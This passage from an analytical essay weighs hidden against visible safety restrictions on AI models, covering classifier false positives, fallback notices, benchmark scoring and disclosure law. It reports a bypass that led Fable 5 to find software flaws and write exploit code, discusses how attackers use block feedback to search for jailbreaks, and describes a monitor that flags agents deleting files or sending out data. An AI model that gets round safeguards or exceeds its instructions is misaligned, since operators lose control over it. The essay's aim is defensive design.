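where *w*(*s*ᵢ) is a weight that rises with the hacker's skill and the sum covers everyone examining the same system. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs something.

Suppose a good hacker would earn $2,000 for reporting a flaw, a bad one could sell it for $50,000, and each has a 20% chance of finding it first. Their expected earnings are $400 and $10,000. If the secrecy of a closed system adds $1,000 worth of work, the bad hacker can still expect a large profit, but the good one can expect to lose money, so secrecy drives away the people who would have reported the flaw.

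Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers and the bad ones tend to gain more from a flaw, a good hacker is more likely to find the first flaw in an open system than in a closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would gain by changing targets.

The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free, and it may not hold if everyone has to pay a little. It also concerns systems whose workings are secret, and a restriction whose action is hidden is only partly similar. But hiding the action makes honest testers' work harder. They can't easily tell whether they have got past the restriction or received a weakened answer, so they have less to report.

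Outside testing helped Anthropic fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report, so the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable. It then started a programme through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, to collect more such reports.

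The fix also made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine programming. Finding a flaw in a visible restriction can therefore lead to a fix that inconveniences everyone else, which Anthropic had hoped to avoid by hiding a restriction.

### False positives since June 2026

Goldman reported Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives after it made the AI development safeguard visible, but no published figure seems to show whether they did. Anthropic has not released a false-positive rate for that classifier, either hidden or visible, so nobody outside the company can check the claim that hiding it made it more precise.

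More is known about the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, because outsiders could count the blocks. In June, an anonymous tester gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set, 15 from each of eight subjects. According to *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
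|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, a subject Anthropic intended to restrict. The overall rate of 36% doesn't apply to ordinary use because half the questions came from biology, chemistry or medicine, and the sample was small, with 15 questions per subject. But the test shows that one person with few resources can expose a bad error in a visible restriction.

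The testing firm Vals AI found a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, the combined system scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the firm counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%. The difference implies that Fable refused more than a third of the questions.

The rates have since fallen. In Anthropic's tests, its August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. At the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking.

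These figures measure the reduction in blocks, not the share that are mistakes. If 100 biology fallbacks became 15, those 15 could all be intended or could include several errors. There also seem to be no comparable figures for Fable 5.2.

Visibility may not have caused the improvement. Anthropic says it rewrote the biology rules with advice from internal and external experts, which it could also have done for a hidden restriction. But complaints about visible blocks gave it a commercial reason to hurry. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

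### Whether the model gives the secret away

Anthropic's password tests suggest that a model may reveal whatever it knows about its restrictions, so the risk depends on which facts it has.

A company doesn't need to protect facts it has already published. Anthropic takes this view of its system prompts, which it publishes. It does not count a technique that gets Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and does not intend to prevent it. This follows Kerckhoffs's advice, because the safeguard doesn't depend on text that the model could repeat.

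The classifier's detailed rules are a different matter, because a model that knew them could help a user predict which requests would get through.

Whether a model can reveal that a restriction has acted depends on the method. Of the three methods in Anthropic's original plan for Fable, prompt modification would have been the easiest to expose, because a user might get the model to repeat the added words. Steering vectors and add-on weights leave no text to repeat, and the experiments on introspection suggest that a model usually wouldn't notice them. A company that wanted to hide a restriction from users would therefore have reason to choose methods that also hide it from the model.

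### Fraud detection and shadow banning

Bank fraud detection is a precedent for hiding a restriction's exact limits, but not for hiding the fact that it has blocked something. Banks keep their exact rules secret because criminals could otherwise keep each payment just inside the limits. But everyone knows that the checks exist, and a customer whose card fails in a shop knows at once that something has stopped the payment. The customer can then call the bank, prove who they are and have the block removed.

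Banks also learn about both kinds of mistake, because honest customers complain about blocked payments and victims dispute fraudulent ones that went through. A hidden restriction on an AI model produces neither kind of report. Honest users don't know they were wrongly restricted, and someone who has got past the restriction has no reason to report it.

In many countries, a bank that reports a customer to the authorities for possible money laundering is required by law not to tell the customer. This secrecy protects an investigation by a public body. By contrast, an AI company that secretly weakens an answer makes that decision and carries it out alone.

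Shadow banning is a closer match to Fable's hidden limits. A social platform that shadow bans a user hides their posts from other people, or shows them to fewer people, while everything looks normal to the user. Online forums used this against spammers because a spammer who didn't notice the ban might keep posting to nobody instead of opening another account.

A hidden ban works best on people who don't check for one. An organised spammer can use a second account to see whether the posts appear, but an ordinary person may think that nobody was interested. People whose posts are simply unpopular can also suspect a ban, much as researchers who got a poor answer from Fable could suspect that the hidden limits had caused it.

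The European Union's Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting the visibility of their posts, except when the posts are deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Legislators therefore accepted the security argument for spam, where volume is good evidence of abuse, but not for ordinary users. A single question about chip design is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than ten thousand identical advertisements.

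### Ways to reveal less without hiding the restriction

A company can limit what attackers learn without hiding that it blocked a request. The simplest way is to give a coarse reason, such as the "cyber" or "bio" category that developers usually see when Fable's classifiers block a request. The category doesn't identify the words that triggered the classifier or show how close the request came to being allowed. An honest user learns enough to rephrase the question or apply for access. An attacker still learns that the attempt failed, so coarse reasons reduce the feedback only slightly.

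Delaying enforcement does more to limit what an attacker learns. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, and a company that suspends an account days later leaves the attacker unsure which request was responsible. Game companies often ban cheaters in batches for the same reason. Delay suits abuse that takes many requests, such as copying a model by collecting its answers, but not questions about a dangerous pathogen, where a single answer could do the damage before the company acts.

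Limits on accounts make it harder to search for a jailbreak, so a visible notice need not give an attacker unlimited feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 5,000 visible blocks to find a jailbreak and the company suspends an account for review after 25. The attacker then needs 200 accounts, and opening that many may attract attention.

Such limits work only if the classifier is reasonably precise. When Fable 5 launched, a pupil revising for a biology exam could have reached 25 blocks in an evening. The company would have to review the conversations before suspending anyone, or count only high-confidence blocks. Large organisations would also need a different limit from individuals, because thousands of employees may share one account.

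Identity checks are the nearest equivalent to Kerckhoffs's key. The company can tell everyone what the public model blocks and give vetted professionals a version that blocks less. An attacker would need a credential, which is harder to get than a cleverly worded prompt. Anthropic expects to keep blocking penetration testing and similar work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.

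Checks of this kind exclude people who have no employer or institution to vouch for them, and they require users to give up some privacy. They are also hard to add quickly. When the export controls of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Attackers can also steal credentials, but a company can cancel a stolen credential immediately, without retraining a classifier or changing anything for other users.

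## Who should tell the user, and how much

A company can announce a restriction through the model's answer, the application around it, the data that developers receive, or a published document. These channels differ in how much they can reveal about a particular request and in who is likely to see them.

### Four places for a notice

Many people use a model through another company's product. That product sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and each response includes data fields for the software to read. A notice in one of these fields reaches the company that built the product, which decides what its customers see.

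| Where the notice appears | Information available | When it can appear | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Whatever the model learned in training or has in its context | During an answer or in a later one | The model guesses, or repeats outdated facts |
| The application | Which classifier fired and which model answered | As soon as the restriction acts | Nobody is looking, or that version can't show the message yet |
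| An API field | The same, in a form that software can read | With each response | The business ignores it or doesn't pass it on |
| A published document | The rule and the reasons for it | Before anyone uses the model | People don't read it, it goes out of date, and it can't identify an affected answer |

The model can help the user plan around a restriction, but it often lacks the facts to do so. When a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, selected Claude Opus and asked which model it was, it answered "Claude Sonnet 4". Someone replied in the forum thread, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, that models often guess their identity and that the menu setting was the reliable guide.

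If a classifier blocks an answer after the model has finished writing it, the model can't explain the block, so the application has to.

Documents can contradict each other as safeguards change. Anthropic's introduction to Fable 5 says developers pay nothing for a request refused before any output. Its guide to refusals says they do pay in three categories: biology, frontier model development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic charges for these because it measures few false positives there. A developer whose harmless request is refused under one of these categories therefore pays for the mistake, and needs a notice to dispute it.

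The application or the API should deliver the notice, because the system behind them has a record of what happened. The company can also copy the notice into the model's context and link it to a document that explains the rule.

### What Anthropic shows

When Anthropic's own applications switch a request to a fallback model, they notify the user and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. If they do, the classifier may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation.

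Users can turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

Anthropic says the notice tells users about the switch, but doesn't say that it gives the cause. A notice without the cause can puzzle users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, memory and material from connected services. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a user whose connected data sources had names that resembled epidemiology terms. The names were apparently enough to trigger the biology classifier, so rewording the question would not have helped.

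Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes what happens to flagged requests to Opus 5.5. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of sending them to another model.

Developers usually also get the category and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." On launch day, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) listed three categories: cybersecurity, biology and the extraction of reasoning. It omitted frontier model development because Anthropic was still hiding that restriction. Frontier model development is now a fourth category, and a fifth covers other parts of the usage policy.

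Anthropic has also added its fallback marker in a case where it was missing. At launch, if a classifier fired before a streamed answer began, the substitute model answered and no marker appeared in the stream. Bricken and colleagues called this retry "invisible", although the response still recorded which model had answered. Anthropic's current format includes a marker in this case too, with the names of both models and the category that caused the switch.

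### What OpenAI shows

For GPT-5.6, a model from earlier in 2026, OpenAI described a message that began "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" and offered a retry with a faster, less capable model. If the check passed, the answer continued. Otherwise the user saw "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

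The same help article said that a series of risky-looking requests could temporarily trigger checks on every request from an account, even those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The later version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits this, along with the exact messages and the faster model. If OpenAI still checks whole accounts, users whose unrelated work is delayed can no longer learn why from the article.

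According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the error "cyber_policy" can tell developers that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access after repeated suspicious activity. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can also mean that a single request looked suspicious, and it may arrive partway through an answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI emails warnings about repeated high-risk requests to the organisation that holds the account. Someone using that organisation's product may notice only a delay or a missing answer.

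GPT-6 Astra has more safeguards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the model's release that they could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Some check for misuse by the user. Another, the misalignment monitor, checks for signs that the model has misunderstood or exceeded its instructions, for example by deleting files or sending out sensitive data.

When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can open "Review findings", read an explanation, and in some cases let the task continue. In the API, the task ends with an error and can't resume. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that in some cases, such as on mobile devices, the company can't explain in detail what the monitor found.

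Astra also refuses more cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, but neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's safety overview mentions telling the people affected. They may see an ordinary refusal and not realise that another user would have got an answer.

Vetted users may not know whether their extra access is on. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals models that refuse less, but requests to GPT-6.1 Terra get the standard safeguards unless the developer selects the Daybreak setting. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response does not confirm that Daybreak is on. An approved user could therefore mistake a standard refusal for a limit of the Daybreak version. Including a field in every response that names the active safeguards would prevent this.

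### Agents that work unattended

A message on a screen doesn't help a user who has left an agent working overnight. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, when a turn is refused, it ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The user may find in the morning that the work stopped soon after it began.

With automatic fallback, the agent continues after a refusal, but a weaker model may do much of the remaining work. Large tasks often involve several agents, and only the one that received the refusal switches models. Fallback settings also don't carry over to model calls that an agent's tools make. The finished report could therefore combine work by Fable and Opus and lack a part that a third agent couldn't complete.

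Ordinary monitoring can miss refusals, because Anthropic's API returns them as successful responses, not errors. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a substitute model, and to set an alert if the two counts differ.

OpenAI can send an alert to a customer's server when its misalignment monitor flags something. The alert contains only an identification number. The customer's software must use that number to fetch the details, and the reason listed there may be blank. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may have finished an action before the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation does not undo earlier actions, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* points out, so someone still has to check what the agent did.

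For unattended work, the notice should be part of the result. The agent's final report could list each step that a restriction affected, the model that completed it, and anything left undone. Software can compile this list from the API fields, so its accuracy needn't depend on the model's memory.

### What notices reveal about test scores

Notices also help evaluators measure what a restriction costs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5's 88.0% beat Fable 5's 84.3% by 3.7 percentage points. Chance aside, this gap must come from the 20.9% of Fable's attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8, since the two models share weights. On those attempts, the average loss was

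3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 percentage points.

A user whose task triggered a safeguard therefore lost almost five times as much as the overall scores suggest. Without a record of the fallbacks, an evaluator would see only two similar scores. By the sample-size formula used earlier for hidden restrictions, the evaluator would need about 1,360 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting any difference.

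Outside testers could not make this comparison in June 2026, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly. They had to decide how to score Fable when Opus had written some of the answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis published a blended score that included Opus's answers. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted refusals as failures.

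A small change in an average can hide the near-total loss of one subject. Leaving out the substitute's answers lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it moved Fable from second place to 94th on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, shows that the form of a notice matters. Its evaluators ran Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log event and not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. They reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus, though the two groups of tasks may also have differed in difficulty. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, but it would have been 21.0% if 35% of tasks had been diverted, so the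 evaluators probably did not count the same tasks in each figure.

A testing tool can also hide a restriction that the developer has announced. Inspect is a model-testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that, by default, a refused task usually scores zero and looks exactly like a genuine failure. Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error instead. *Fallbacks* also says that Anthropic's API does not report the category after a fallback, but Anthropic's guide shows the category in the marker. An evaluator who relied on *Fallbacks* might not look for the category.

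The problem continued after June. When the software company Zapier tested Opus 5.5 on its AutomationBench, it ran the model without a fallback and counted every safeguard intervention as a failure. Anthropic noted that this made the score lower than the performance users would see in practice.

Evaluators should publish both kinds of score and the share of tasks that a restriction affected. They should also give the date of the test, because the company can retune its classifiers without changing the model's name.

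### What the law requires

Several laws already require AI companies to disclose limits on their models, but mostly in general documents. None clearly requires a notice each time a restriction takes effect.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. A restriction that weakens help with chip design is plausibly one of those limitations. But Article 53 doesn't require developers to inform those businesses' customers, and it lets them protect trade secrets. Anthropic described Fable's hidden limits in the system card, which might have been enough to meet the requirement.

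California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to release each new model with a public report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on its use. This requirement could cover only the terms of use, not technical limits. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in violation of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI had also rerouted some requests to that model without telling users, but the accusation was not about the rerouting.

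A user complaining about their own experience would most likely rely on consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars businesses from omitting material information if the omission is likely to change the average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy or keep a subscription. Hiding the information, or providing it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. A subscriber who paid for Fable and often received Opus without knowing it would have a reasonable argument. The case against the limits on AI development is weaker, because they affected very little traffic and mostly concerned businesses, which the directive does not protect.

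In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Both the American and European rules now apply to AI companies, but no court seems to have applied either to a hidden restriction.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, such as a social network, to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content as illegal or against its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to appeal. This duty concerns material that users provide, so it does not clearly extend to answers that a model writes, but it is still a useful template for an AI company's notices.

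### One request at four levels of notice

Suppose a student asks Opus 5.5 to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a chip, for an unusual AI processor. The student wants to use it for weather forecasts. The classifier for frontier model development flags the request anyway, and Opus 5 answers instead. A company building a competing language model, in breach of Anthropic's terms, sends the same request, and an outside evaluator includes it in a test.

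| Notice | The student | The competitor | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets a weaker answer and may blame the chip or the code | Must score many attempts to find out whether the restriction acted | Records a poor result for Opus 5.5 |
| "This answer is limited" | Knows to look elsewhere, but not what caused the limit | Learns after each attempt whether it got through | Can separate the affected answer, but can't explain it |
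| Category: frontier model development | Recognises the mistake and can report it | Learns little more, having expected this category | Can count how often each classifier fires |
| Full rule, with the trigger and threshold | Knows exactly what to change | Sees how close each attempt came and can adjust the next one | Can reproduce the decision and look for errors in the rule |

Companies have used the two middle levels. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a developer using GPT-5 posted an error that described the prompt only as "potentially violating our usage policy". Microsoft says its Azure service, which also offers OpenAI's models, returns an error that identifies the category.

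Naming the restricted category in an existing notice gives a competitor little new information, because someone deliberately testing a restriction usually knows which one it is.

Information theory can measure how much more the student learns than the competitor from seeing the category. A message that the reader expected with probability *p* conveys −log₂ *p* bits of information. If the competitor is 95% sure which category will appear, seeing it conveys about 0.07 bits. The student may have attached several files and have no idea which of Anthropic's five categories applies. If all five seem equally likely, seeing the category conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, more than thirty times as much. These probabilities are illustrative, and an attacker whose request touches several restricted subjects would learn more than this competitor.

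Telling the user the filter's category is therefore the best default. A notice to the student could read: "Opus 5 answered this request because an automated filter for frontier AI development flagged it. The filter sometimes flags harmless work. You can edit your request, report a mistake or read what the filter covers."

The notice could also show whether the flag came from the message, a file or a search result. This would show an attacker which part to change, but it would keep honest users from rewriting a question that didn't cause the flag. The company might reasonably leave this detail out for a restriction on dangerous pathogens. It should keep the threshold and the exact trigger private in every case. An evaluator who needs them could sign a confidentiality agreement, since a company that already vets customers for less restricted models could vet evaluators the same way.
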